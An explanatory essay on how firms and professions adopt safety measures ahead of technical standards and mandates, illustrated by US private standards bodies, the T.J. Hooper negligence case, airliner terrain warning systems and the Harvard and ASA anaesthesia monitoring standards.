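# Voluntary adoption of safety measures before technical standards exist

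## What technical standards are and why safety measures often come first

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to build, test or measure something. Many standards cover routine details such as the pitch of a screw thread or the size of a torch battery. A smaller number exist to prevent injury, and these often arrive late. Firms and professions start using a safety measure, sometimes years before any committee has agreed how to build or test it and before any law requires it. This early adoption protects some people sooner than a standard could, and later standards tend to include what the adopters learned.

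### Who writes standards, and when they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that national bodies have voted on. In the United States, private organizations do most of the work of setting standards, but this was not inevitable. *The Business of Standards and the Limits of Government* recounts that the leaders of the federal Bureau of Standards, which Congress created at the start of the twentieth century, wanted a key role in this work, but a private body called the American Engineering Standards Committee took it from them.

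Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, studied the US standards system. A 1983 federal directory listed about 420 private organisations with some 32,000 standards between them. Cheit thought at least a thousand of these standards mattered much to the public, most of them for health and safety reasons. The organisations that write standards include trade associations, engineering societies and open membership bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), where volunteers draft in committee and the members vote on the result. At Underwriters Laboratories (UL), by contrast, staff engineers write the standards, and manufacturers pay UL to test their products against them. Checking a product against a standard is called conformity assessment, whether the manufacturer or an outsider does it.

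A voluntary standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when a public authority cites it, as American towns cite UL standards in their building codes. According to the legal scholars Coglianese and Scheffler, US federal regulations contain more than 17,000 references to private standards. A cited standard becomes part of a mandate, a legal duty to use a safety measure, which somebody then has to enforce. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes enforcement options ranging from permits before an activity starts to penalties after a complaint or an accident. Agencies have also cited standards carelessly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, once adopted hundreds of private standards wholesale, some of them long defunct.

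Commercial pressure can make private standards about as binding as law. Cheit found that gas utilities generally would not install an appliance without the gas industry's own certificate, and large retailers wrote private standards into their purchase orders.

### Fixing the design or the result

A design standard specifies the product or equipment itself. For instance, NFPA's standard for aircraft fire extinguishers specifies the type and number that an aircraft must carry. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the design open. The gas industry's standard for room heaters, for example, includes a test of whether the heater ignites clothing, but lets the maker decide how to prevent it.

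The drawback of prescribing a design is that the standard's writer may not know the alternatives. OSHA once proposed smaller grates over the pits into which trucks tip grain, apparently without knowing how grate size affects the flow of grain or that operators had other ways to remove debris. A performance standard avoids this error but depends on a good test, which is hard to devise. UL wanted tests that it could defend, repeat and run cheaply. It had none for creosote, the deposit that wood smoke leaves in a chimney, because building up real creosote takes too long and critics would attack any substitute. Kerosene heaters flare up when petrol gets into the fuel, but nobody could say how much petrol a fair test should add, so UL tested with pure kerosene.

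Safety measures often come before standards partly because an engineer can fit a device if they judge that it will help, while a committee has to agree on how to measure the result before it can specify it.

### How long a standard takes

Standards bodies' procedures add further delay. According to ISO, anyone proposing a standard there must first show worldwide demand for it. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes a similar test of need as common among standards bodies. Pointing to a measure already in use is probably the easiest way to show demand.

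*Opplæringstrinn II*, course notes from Standard Norge, the Norwegian national body, sets out ISO's timetable. National bodies first vote on the proposal, by default for 12 weeks. A working group of experts then agrees on a working draft, and the parent committee votes on a further draft for eight weeks or more, though it can skip this stage. The enquiry draft follows, with eight weeks for translation and a 12-week ballot of ISO's national members. ISO then publishes the standard, usually without a final approval ballot. The default timetable allows 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 months to reach publication. Both periods begin when the proposal passes, so they exclude any years an industry spends arguing over whether it needs a standard.

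Other bodies vary widely in how long they take to write standards. UL could write one in weeks or months when a manufacturer brought in a new product, because it could not sell the test without a standard. NFPA committees took years. Government agencies were not consistently slower or faster. OSHA took almost ten years to write a rule on grain elevators, the tall silos where dust can explode, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finished a cabin fire rule in less than a year.

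### Which comes first

A safety measure may come first, then a standard, then a mandate. Cheit examined four hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written standards, and in all four the private standard came first. NFPA addressed aircraft fire extinguishers more than ten years before the FAA issued even advisory guidance, and almost thirty years before the FAA adopted a binding rule. Private standards often came after the products themselves. According to Cheit, UL and the gas industry's laboratory were reviewing manufacturers' existing designs more than writing product standards.

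A standard can also come before there is much experience with the hazard or the remedy. UL certified woodstoves for decades without any estimate of how many people they injured. In 1975 NFPA added a requirement to its electrical code for ground-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the current before a shock can kill. An employee attributed the decision to "almost intuition", and a later federal analysis found that the cost per life saved could exceed $7 million.

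In the remaining order, the mandate comes before the standard. Unvented gas heaters can poison a room, and an inexpensive oxygen depletion sensor, already in use in Europe, guards against this. The American industry committee would not require the sensor. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), convinced by federal experiments that it was reliable, made it compulsory, and the committee added it to the private standard only afterwards. The CPSC later revoked its own rule as no longer necessary. The European Union has chosen this order for AI. It has already passed a law, and harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail.

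Cheit tried to judge which side did better, using a deliberately generous test. A standard counted as reasonable if credible evidence pointed to benefits that were more than trivial and not badly out of proportion to the costs.

| Hazard | Private standard | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | Reasonable (UL) | Too strict (CPSC) |
| Gas room heaters | Reasonable (gas industry) | Reasonable (CPSC) |
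| Grain elevators | Too lax (NFPA) | Reasonable (OSHA) |
| Fire in aircraft | Too strict (NFPA) | Too strict (FAA) |

Eight standards from one country are weak evidence for a general rule, and the data did not allow a proper comparison of costs and benefits. They are still evidence against the common assumption that private standards are always weaker. Private and government standards differed more clearly in timing. Private bodies acted early and kept revising their standards, whereas agencies tended to act once, after a disaster, and then leave the rule alone. However, agencies were willing to force a new technology on an industry or to protect people from their own mistakes, which private committees mostly were not.

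### How early adoption shapes the standard

Early adopters most obviously contribute field data, which show how a measure performs in ordinary use. The sensor's European record gave American officials something to work from, although they still had to establish that it would work with American fuels. But early use produces evidence only if somebody has the money and motive to collect it, and firms seldom share what they learn. The gas industry ran a voluntary national scheme for reporting appliance accidents, but according to a staff member, only one of its reports reached a standards committee in 1985. Cheit's explanation is that every firm benefits from such data whether or not it has paid for them, and that a file of injuries can be used against a firm in court. Better information came from public bodies such as the CPSC, which gathered injury reports daily from hospital emergency rooms.

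A measure can also become a de facto standard if most of an industry uses it, even though no standards body has adopted it. The people who write the formal standard then tend to copy the measure. UL could certify new products quickly only by writing prevailing business practice into its requirements. "We are always following the crowd," an engineer at the gas industry's laboratory told Cheit. The laboratories could push a firm that fell below the accepted level of safety to meet it, but they could not easily change that level.

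People who have built, tested or run a device have most of the practical knowledge about it, and some of them sit on the committees that write standards. One of the most active members in the revision of NFPA's aircraft standard, for example, had supervised a study of hand-held extinguishers. At the CPSC, by contrast, three of the commissioners in 1985 were lawyers and none was an engineer, and its staff took years to separate the different types of space heater in their injury statistics. But committee members also have interests in the outcome, since employers or trade associations sponsor nearly all of them. Makers of dust-control equipment, for instance, argued on the grain committee for more dust control. Consumer groups rarely had the means to attend. Rules requiring a balance of interests usually applied to the body that reviewed a draft, not to the people who wrote it.

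Adopters can also show a regulator that a measure is affordable. Agencies have little first-hand knowledge of costs and suspect, sometimes rightly, that industry exaggerates them. In Cheit's four cases, the government probably underestimated costs each time. The FAA assumed that airlines would buy the cheapest smoke detectors, and it left out the extra training that a new type of extinguisher required. A firm that has bought the equipment and trained its staff can give the regulator actual figures, though it may have reasons not to.

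### The T.J. Hooper

Early adoption of safety measures can change legal duties even where no standards body or legislature has acted. Courts expect a certain level of precaution, called the standard of care, and falling below it is negligence. A much-cited American case shows how a few careful firms can raise that level for everyone else.

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for northern ports, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that part of the route. By noon the next day a gale had caught both of them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sank after the tugs had taken off the crews. Four other tugs that had set out the same afternoon had sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified, and Coxe (1931) concluded in the trial judgment, *The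 T.J. Hooper*, that they had sheltered because of radio weather reports from the naval station at Arlington. The *Hooper*'s radio was practically useless and the *Montrose*'s was home-made. One of the two tugs' captains admitted that with those reports he would "quite likely" have sheltered too, and the other admitted that he certainly would have.

No statute required these tugs to carry a radio. The radio law covered only steamers with fifty or more people aboard, and exempted short routes. Coxe still held the tugs unseaworthy, partly because seaworthiness changes as equipment improves and partly because carrying a radio was customary. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried one, which Coxe considered an almost universal practice.

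The tug owner appealed and lost again, but Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, gave a different reason. Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for economics students, reprints the central passage. Hand found "no custom at all" because one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. Coxe too had noted that many sets belonged to the captains, so the two judges disagreed less than it seems. Hand held that the absence of a custom was no defence. Common practice is usually prudent, he reasoned, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must have the last word. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if kept up, and gave the barges great protection. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and the court could say "that they were right, and the others too slack."

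One firm's precaution thus became evidence against its competitors without first becoming a technical standard. Fifty years later, New York's highest court considered the same kind of evidence in *Trimarco v. Klein*, which Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reproduces. A man injured by ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure relied on proof that shatterproof glass was becoming usual in such enclosures. A jury awarded him $240,000, and the appeal judges divided sharply. A judgment is a limited substitute for a standard, however, because it comes after the loss and may not define the precaution required. Hand did not have to decide what an "adequate" radio was.

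Liability can also discourage early adoption. If a new safety device fails, its maker may be worse off in court than if it had done nothing about the danger. Committee members privately told Cheit that this was one reason they resisted the oxygen sensor. They expected it to save lives, but they feared that juries would blame the manufacturer for the occasional death it did not prevent.

### Lock-in and the avoidance of mandates

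Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even when a better one exists. UL's standard for metal chimneys is an example. Critics wanted chimneys that could withstand higher temperatures, but UL said publicly that a stricter standard might unlawfully exclude some products from the market. Its officials privately gave Cheit a more convincing reason. Hundreds of thousands of chimneys built to the old standard were still in use, and in some states a plaintiff could cite the improvement as proof that the old version had been inadequate. The legal risk of admitting that the standard needed work therefore grew as more chimneys were built to it.

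Regular revision helps somewhat. NFPA is supposed to review each standard every five years. The CPSC, by contrast, learned of several problems with its woodstove labels but did not seriously consider amending the rule, because writing it had taken so much effort. But a revision cycle also makes it easy to postpone changes. The surface temperature of gas heaters stayed on the gas committee's agenda for over twenty years without apparent effect.

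The other danger is that an industry will adopt a modest measure to hold off a mandate. Cheit doubts that this motive explains much, since private standards far outnumber public ones and most faced no threat of regulation. The motive can even lead to stricter standards, because firms do not know how little would satisfy the government and may do more than necessary. He found it to be a dominant influence only in the case of gas heaters. While the CPSC deliberated, the gas heater committee tightened several requirements but still refused to require the sensor, which the CPSC wanted most. The threat of regulation achieved less with grain elevators. A series of explosions in 1977 and 1978 had made dust the obvious problem, and NFPA's committee knew that OSHA was preparing a rule. The committee improved its standard in a few respects to try to prevent the rule, but left out serious controls on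 dust.

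## Terrain warning systems in airliners

US airlines have fitted two generations of a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The government ordered the first in 1974, before any technical standard for it existed. Airlines started buying the second in 1996, before there was a standard or a mandate. The two episodes are fairly comparable because the hazard and the regulator were the same.

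The hazard is called controlled flight into terrain. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the rule that made the second device compulsory, defines it as an accident in which a qualified crew flies a properly working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, apparently without realising it. Often darkness or cloud hides the ground, and the crew has lost track of the aircraft's position or height.

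### The first device and its blind spot

The first device, the ground proximity warning system, used a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the surface below. A computer compared this height with the rate of descent and the positions of the landing gear and flaps. If the combination was dangerous, the computer set off a light and an audible alarm.

The system could not detect the ground ahead, so its computer could project the flight path forward but had to estimate the coming terrain from the ground already crossed. That worked for a gentle slope, which shows up early as a steady loss of height, but a steep ridge at the end of a flat valley was almost undetectable until the aircraft was nearly over it. According to the FAA, warnings typically came 20 seconds or less before impact, while pilot and aircraft together needed 12 to 15 seconds to respond. The system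 was also less sensitive once the crew had lowered the gear and flaps, since an aircraft about to land is supposed to be near the ground.

### The 1974 mandate

After several airline crashes of this kind, the FAA took only three months to turn a proposal into a mandate. *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, issued in December 1974, gave airlines until 1 December 1975 to install the systems in every large jet and turboprop (a propeller aircraft with turbine engines). Some commenters argued that crews already had enough instruments and procedures to avoid hitting the ground. The FAA agreed that these were adequate if crews used them properly, but pointed out that crews had hit the ground anyway.

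The rule required both a visual and an audible warning, but it described what the device had to sense in general terms and contained few numbers. The FAA had wanted warnings at any height below 3,000 feet, but lowered the limit to 2,500 feet because the radio altimeters then in use could not measure greater heights. Several commenters urged the agency to issue a technical standard quickly. The FAA promised one soon and said that in the meantime it would approve each installation under its general requirements for aircraft equipment.

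The FAA issued the standard, TSO-C92, in May 1975, seven months before the deadline. A technical standard order (TSO) sets the minimum performance for a piece of equipment. Some operators had installed the device before anyone required it, and the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* amendment of that month let them keep equipment that fell short of the new standard only until January 1977. One commenter objected that this penalised the operators who had acted first, and that their equipment had already been proven over many flight hours. The FAA replied that leaving substandard systems in use would not be in the public interest, and that modifying or replacing them was not an unreasonable burden.

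By autumn, the airlines' trade body, the Air Transport Association, expected its members to have only 78.5 per cent of their aircraft ready by the deadline because of late deliveries and certification delays. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* amendment of October 1975 therefore allowed extensions to June 1976 for operators who could show that the delay was beyond their control.

The more serious problem was false alarms. In November the FAA accepted a forecast that airlines would get "hundreds of false and nuisance warnings each week" once the deadline passed. The agency feared that pilots would permanently lose confidence in the system, so it allowed aircraft to take off with the device installed but not working. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning System*, a special rule of December 1975, gives September 1976 as the latest date for making the device reliable. The rule also excused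 aircraft with 30 seats or fewer and below certain weight limits while the agency considered new standards for them.

The device was therefore immature when the FAA made it compulsory. A year of use on a few dozen aircraft would probably have exposed the false alarms before they could affect the whole fleet. But waiting would have left crews without a warning for that year, and the device did work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and advises the FAA, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1992) that the device had reduced these crashes on US airlines, and cited many reports from crews it had saved.

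The device may not account for all of the reduction. In 1976, airports were also receiving a computer program that alerted air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low, according to the agency's magazine, FAA World (1976). Because the two measures arrived at almost the same time, their effects are hard to separate.

### A standard that stopped moving

Within weeks of the mandate, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1975) welcomed the rule but warned of the system's limits on final approach. It asked for an additional alarm when an aircraft sank below the radio beam that guides it to the runway. The FAA added this requirement, with a deadline of June 1976. It then left the standard's performance requirements unchanged for more than 15 years, although manufacturers kept improving their products.

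TSO-C92 allowed a device to give the same "pull up" warning for four different dangers. In 1978 the crew of a Boeing 727 approaching Pensacola, Florida, thought the warning referred to their rate of descent. The captain slowed the descent, but the aircraft still hit the water, and three passengers drowned. By then, at least one manufacturer was selling a system that named the danger, and the NTSB asked the FAA to require this. In 1987 the FAA declined, saying that the existing rules were adequate if crews followed procedure.

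Two years later a chartered Boeing 707 with an early-model warning device struck a ridge in the Azores, killing all 144 people aboard. The crew had six and a half seconds' warning and apparently did not act on it at once. A climb of about 100 feet would have cleared the crest. The NTSB calculated that a newer device, which took airspeed into account, could have given as much as 28 seconds' warning. Many airliners still had equipment that met only the minimum standard, and because that standard did not rise, their owners had no legal reason to replace it.

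The FAA extended the requirement to smaller aircraft last. In 1974 it had refused to exempt large turboprops because the accident record did not support the claim that they were less at risk than jets. Four years later it extended the requirement to commuter and charter jets with ten or more seats but left out turboprops, because of a general belief that they could regain height more quickly. Later studies found many turboprop crashes that the device could have prevented, and in 1992 the FAA extended the requirement to turboprops with ten or more seats.

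### Looking ahead with a map

In its 1992 letter, the NTSB raised the possibility of storing a map of the world's terrain on board and comparing it with the aircraft's position. It thought this would be complex and asked only for a database of airport locations. By early 1996, AlliedSignal, an American equipment maker, had a system with the full terrain map nearly ready for sale, which it called the enhanced ground proximity warning system.

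The enhanced system takes the aircraft's position from its navigation equipment and looks up the surrounding ground in the database to check the path ahead. Fitzsimmons, reporting for the magazine *Flight International*, described a spoken caution about 60 seconds before a projected impact and an order to pull up at 30 seconds. AlliedSignal had chosen these times using accident data. Earlier alerts were technically possible but would have caused more false alarms. The pilots also see high ground nearby on a display. The system keeps working when the aircraft is set up for landing, and a descent towards the ground anywhere except near a runway triggers an alert.

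On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, while coming in to land, and 159 people died. The aircraft carried the older warning device, which was compulsory, but the warning came too late for the crew to clear the mountain. By the following March British Airways had the enhanced system on a Boeing 747, United Airlines was preparing to fit it to 20 Airbus A320s, and American planned to join the trials. American's lead technical pilot, Barry Trudeau, told Fitzsimmons that the airline would not buy the system "without a rigorous testing programme".

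A standard might have settled several questions that airlines and aircraft makers instead had to debate themselves. Boeing did not want the terrain picture to replace the weather radar automatically, and Airbus was reportedly unhappy with the spoken order to pull up. It was also unclear whether regulators should certify the system as an alarm or as a source of navigation. Operators meeting at AlliedSignal's factory that March agreed to start with a simple installation, with a separate switch for the display, and to move to a fully integrated one later. The two sides agreed to leave the disputes with the aircraft makers unresolved.

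American went ahead with a $20 million contract in September 1996 and, according to Flight International, planned to equip 635 aircraft by mid-1999. Alaska Airlines and United were also installing the system, and the US Air Force decided to buy it without waiting for the FAA. The first version worked only in aircraft with digital electronics, so operators of older aircraft had to wait for another model.

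In late 1997 the Air Transport Association prepared a joint programme under which the major US airlines would voluntarily equip all their aircraft. Lopez, also in *Flight International*, reported that the head of the FAA had recently told industry officials to expect a mandate. The airlines therefore knew they would probably have to buy the system and were mostly choosing when. But Transportation Secretary Rodney Slater said the programme would start up to a year "sooner than if the government had acted alone," according to Aviation Week's *U.S. airlines get jump on ground proximity warning rule*.

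### From proposal to standard

The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998), issued in August, proposed requiring the system on all US-registered turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, including company aircraft that had never been required to carry the older device. AlliedSignal estimated that this would cover up to 20,000 aircraft, more than double its estimate for commercial aircraft alone. Warwick reported that AlliedSignal was developing smaller and cheaper models as a result.

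This time the FAA drafted the standard alongside the mandate. It published a first draft of TSO-C151 in November 1998, received about 300 suggested changes and accepted most of them. It published a second draft in May 1999 and the final standard in August, seven months before the mandate. TSO-C151 is a performance standard, open to competing designs. Instead of using AlliedSignal's product name, the FAA called the required equipment a "terrain awareness and warning system" because it expected other companies to make different systems that would qualify.

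Charter operators complained that only one approved warning system existed and asked for ten years to comply. By the time the FAA issued the final rule, it could answer that several other manufacturers had developed systems and that AlliedSignal had cut its prices in response.

The standard has two classes. Class A includes all the functions of the older device and needs a radio altimeter, and the rule also requires a terrain display. Class A is mandatory for airlines and for commuter and charter aircraft with ten or more seats. Class B is a small box that compares the aircraft's position with the database and gives a few basic warnings. It is the minimum for private and business aircraft with six or more seats and for charter aircraft with six to nine. Class B was added mainly to reduce cost, since a unit sold for about $7,000 and needed few connections to other systems.

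The FAA published the final rule on 29 March 2000. Aircraft built after March 2002 had to have the system from the start, and older ones had until 29 March 2005 to install it. The airlines had asked for an assurance that systems already installed would count. The FAA agreed, provided that it had approved the installation and the equipment met TSO-C151. Early buyers fared much better than in 1975. They also had less to fear from the standard because the FAA had a working product to refer to when writing it. For example, the FAA expected manufacturers to give at least 20 seconds' warning, and the system already on sale gave its first alert 60 seconds ahead.

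### The evidence behind the rule

The FAA relied mainly on two studies by the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, the Department of Transportation's research centre. Volpe examined past crashes to determine whether the older or the enhanced device would have warned the crew in time to avoid each one. Across both studies, it found that the enhanced device could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the crashes.

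The larger study covered 44 crashes of private and business turbine aircraft between 1985 and 1994, in which 131 people died. All the aircraft had been working normally and no pilot was impaired. The older device could have prevented 33 of the crashes, and the enhanced one 42. Most of the benefit for these aircraft would therefore have come from having either device. The airline study made a stronger case for replacing the older device, because it found four jet crashes over ten years that the enhanced system would have prevented but even the best version of the older one would not.

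Critics disputed the method. The National Business Aviation Association reviewed the same accidents and found only six that might count as controlled flight into terrain, blaming most on poor procedure or bad weather. The FAA reasonably replied that a crew flying into a hill has nearly always made a mistake first, and that a warning exists to catch it. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association made the better objection that nobody could know whether those crews would have responded correctly and in time. The Pensacola and Azores crews had both heard a warning and still hit the surface. A full minute's notice makes a correct response much more likely, but the figure of 95 per cent is best read as an upper estimate. It was also based on past crashes, with little evidence from the airlines' use of the new system.

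Volpe's analysts thought the terrain display might be more valuable than the alarms, because a crew that can see a mountain on a screen can steer away long before an alarm sounds. The FAA used this argument to require the display in airliners, but when it explained why small aircraft could do without one, it wrote that "the display itself does not save lives". It seems to have made this exception because of the cost of fitting a screen in an old, small aircraft.

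### Costs and objections

The FAA estimated the benefits of the rule at about 3.6 times its cost of $345 million. Both the benefit and cost estimates exclude aircraft whose owners had already bought the system or were expected to buy it without the rule.

| Operators | Equipment | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Class A | $494 million | $151 million |
| Commuter and charter | Class A or B, by number of seats | $88 million | $30 million |
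| Private and business | Class B | $648 million | $164 million |

The agency admitted that its first estimates had been too low. Aircraft manufacturers put the cost of equipping an existing small turbine aircraft at between $34,600 and $141,163, depending on what else the aircraft needed. Class B equipment resolved much of this complaint by reducing the expected cost per private aircraft to slightly more than $10,000. The estimate for all private aircraft fell from $415 million in the proposal to $164 million.

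About half of the more than 200 comments came from the parachuting community, which also sent 254 form letters. Parachute aircraft fly by day in clear weather close to their home airport, and the FAA exempted them when flying within 50 nautical miles of that airport. It also exempted crop-spraying and firefighting flights. Groups representing business and private aircraft owners did not get an exemption, although they argued that training and voluntary purchases would do more good. The FAA answered that training alone had failed even among airline pilots, and that "many owners/operators do not take voluntary action".

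Air tour companies objected that they had recently spent more than $41,000 per aircraft on the older device to meet the 1992 extension and would now have to replace it. The FAA did not accept this as a reason to wait, replying that the companies would have written off the cost over ten years by the time the new rule applied to them.

### What early adoption achieved

By mid-1999, before the standard was final, airlines had installed or ordered terrain warning systems for 3,338 of the 6,907 aircraft in the US airline fleet. These included about 59 per cent of the jets but only 11 per cent of the turboprops. The share was also about 11 per cent among charter aircraft with six to nine seats, and about 10 per cent among private and business aircraft. Many passengers on the big airlines' jets therefore had the protection years before the 2005 deadline, while those on small regional and charter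 aircraft mostly had to wait for the mandate.

The FAA treated these early purchases as "an independent industry decision" and did not attribute them to the rule, which probably gives the airlines too much credit. American's order appears independent, since it came nearly two years before the proposal and after the airline had lost one of its own aircraft. The joint programme of 1997 is harder to classify, because its members already expected a mandate. The mandate was also the main reason equipment became cheaper, since small aircraft became a large market only when the FAA proposed to include them.

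*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), a report by an FAA official, gave the results 14 months after the deadline. No US-registered aircraft with the new system had ever had an accident of this kind, and at least 95 per cent of the people aboard US airliners were flying with it. According to Volpe's analysts, the system would have prevented eight US airline crashes in the ten years to 1995.

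A short period without a crash proves little for airline jets, because such crashes were already rare. The record for private and business aircraft is stronger evidence if most owners met the deadline, because that group had been losing about four aircraft a year to preventable crashes. Potter counted only aircraft that had the system, so his figures do not measure the change in total accidents. New training requirements for airline crews also took effect in 1998 and may have helped.

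The rule did not cover helicopters, piston-engined aircraft or turbine aircraft with fewer than six passenger seats. After a helicopter crashed at night in the Gulf of Mexico, killing all ten people aboard, the NTSB asked for larger helicopters to have the system too. According to Potter, the FAA first wanted to check that the existing equipment would not produce too many false alarms.

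## Patient monitoring during anaesthesia

In 1985 the nine teaching hospitals of Harvard Medical School adopted minimum rules for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The hospitals faced no impending mandate, unlike most airlines that bought terrain warning systems in the late 1990s. Anaesthetists across the United States soon followed similar rules, which came to include the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The evidence that this monitoring saves lives is weaker than its near-universal use suggests, largely because the accidents it guards against are rare.

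A patient under general anaesthesia cannot report that something is wrong and often depends on a machine to breathe. If a hose comes loose, or the breathing tube goes into the gullet instead of the windpipe, lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes. Islam and Auerbach write in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that until the 1960s, anaesthetists relied on a blood pressure cuff, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a stethoscope and their own vigilance. Many more instruments arrived over the next two decades, and practice varied widely. The two that mattered most were the pulse oximeter, which shines light through a fingertip or ear lobe to measure oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath to show whether air is reaching the lungs.

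### The claims behind the Harvard rules

Malpractice suits against American doctors multiplied from the mid-1970s, and accidents under anaesthesia led to some very large awards. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls a 1982 television programme about such accidents, subtitled "6000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". Eichhorn was an anaesthetist at Harvard, where anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty but accounted for over 12 per cent of malpractice payouts. The national figures were similar.

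*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) is a national study of 1,541 closed malpractice claims, meaning claims that the parties had settled or a court had decided. Breathing problems led to 522 of the claims, and 85 per cent of those cases ended in death or brain damage. The median payment was $200,000. Inadequate ventilation was the most common cause, followed by a breathing tube placed in the gullet and difficulty inserting the tube.

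Harvard's hospitals insured themselves against malpractice, so they bore the cost of such accidents. Their insurance body asked how many were preventable, and a committee under Eichhorn reviewed past claims and incidents. It concluded that more careful monitoring would help significantly. The committee thus had a file of real accidents and a sponsor who stood to save money by studying it, both of which Cheit found that standards committees usually lacked. In *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986) hoped that the rules would prevent injuries and help to counter "explosive increases" in malpractice costs.

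### What the rules required, and of whom

The Harvard department adopted its rules on 25 March 1985 and revised them that July. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* (Gravenstein, 1986) reprints most of them. The anaesthetist had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and keep an ECG on display throughout. Every anaesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyser with an alarm for low levels, and every mechanical ventilator needed an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit became disconnected.

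The core of the rules was continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation. The department let the anaesthetist choose among several methods for this, some without electronics, such as watching the breathing bag or feeling the pulse. This part of the rules therefore resembled a performance standard. Several rules also allowed exceptions where compliance was "clinically impractical". Eichhorn and his co-authors considered the whole set affordable and achievable in any setting. They had expected resistance from colleagues but met none.

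No law or outside body required a hospital to have the rules, but once the department had adopted them, its anaesthetists had to comply. Eichhorn and colleagues rejected the words "suggestions" and "guidelines" because they thought basic monitoring too important to be optional. A month before Harvard acted, the Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists had endorsed similar but looser guidelines, which recommended any two of three measures: blood pressure readings, a continuous ECG, or a stethoscope on the chest or in the gullet.

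Calling the rules "standards" also had legal consequences. A doctor who deliberately ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court, because the profession had put the standard of care in writing. Eichhorn saw this as an obvious incentive to comply. Physicians also had reason to fear that outsiders trying to control the cost and quality of health care would impose rules on them. A 1987 summary of the Harvard paper praised it as a response from within the profession.

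### Adoption by the national society

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) was already looking for something similar. Its president in 1984, Ellison Pierce, was particularly worried about deaths in which nobody noticed in time that the breathing tube was in the gullet. He started a committee on standards, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought the unpublished Harvard rules as a model. The committee reviewed the medical literature and malpractice files from Harvard's insurer, Washington State and the ASA's own study of closed claims. In October 1986 the ASA's House of Delegates adopted national standards based closely on Harvard's.

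| Measure | Harvard, 1985 | ASA, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist present throughout | Required | Required |
| Blood pressure and heart rate every five minutes | Required | Required |
| Continuous ECG | Required | Required |
| Oxygen analyser | Required | Required |
| Alarm for a disconnected ventilator | Required | Required |
| Capnography | One of several accepted methods | Encouraged |
| Pulse oximetry | Not required | Encouraged |

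The resolution passed easily, partly because most anaesthetists already did much of what it asked. But some still left patients alone on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment, and national insurance data showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many accidents. According to Eichhorn, the real aim was to change behaviour by replacing a glance around the room every five minutes with constant attention, which the instruments were there to support. Labour epidurals fell outside the standards, as they had at Harvard.

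No one could cite a study showing that the measures worked. Seven months before the vote, Gravenstein warned that anaesthetists would "search in vain" for scientific evidence that any such set of rules would help the average patient. He still expected the rules to spread, because once respected experts had published them, critics would ask anyone who ignored them whether the measures could do harm and whether they might help. An anaesthetist who conceded that they might help would have taken the first step towards adopting them.

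He was right about the spread. About 15 years later, Islam and Auerbach reviewed the evidence and found that virtually all American anaesthetists followed the ASA standards, although the United States still had no mandatory regulations on monitoring.

### Why oximetry had to wait

Some anaesthetists wanted the ASA to make pulse oximetry compulsory from the start, but the committee decided against it. Eichhorn reported at the time, in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, that oximeters and capnographs were very expensive, that the committee had doubts about how consistently they performed, and that manufacturers might not be able to meet the demand. The Anesthesia Safety Consortium had already recommended capnography and some way to measure patients' oxygenation, but it included industry representatives, who presumably stood to gain from the sales.

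The committee expected to require oximetry eventually and decided to wait for the first revision. Pierce predicted that by the end of 1988 enough oximeters would be on the market for every operating room in the country. The ASA began requiring continuous oximetry in 1989 and capnography in later years.

The ASA encouraged oximetry first and required it once hospitals could buy the machines. This avoided the kind of trouble that followed the FAA's 1974 mandate for ground proximity warning systems. In the meantime, patients in hospitals without oximeters went without whatever protection the machines offered, though how much they offered is still disputed.

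### Accident reviews and a randomised trial

Eichhorn himself carried out the best-known study of the Harvard rules. He reviewed accidents reported to the hospitals' insurer between 1976 and 1988, when anaesthetists there treated just over a million relatively healthy patients. As Islam and Auerbach recount, he found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. In eight of them, which he classed as preventable, the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after Harvard adopted its rules.

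The difference was not statistically significant, although it looks large. The rules were in force for about a quarter of the period. If the number of operations was steady and the rules made no difference, about three of the 11 accidents should have fallen in that quarter, and the chance of seeing one or none was about one in five. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of anything else that changed over those years. Eichhorn was also assessing rules that his own committee had written.

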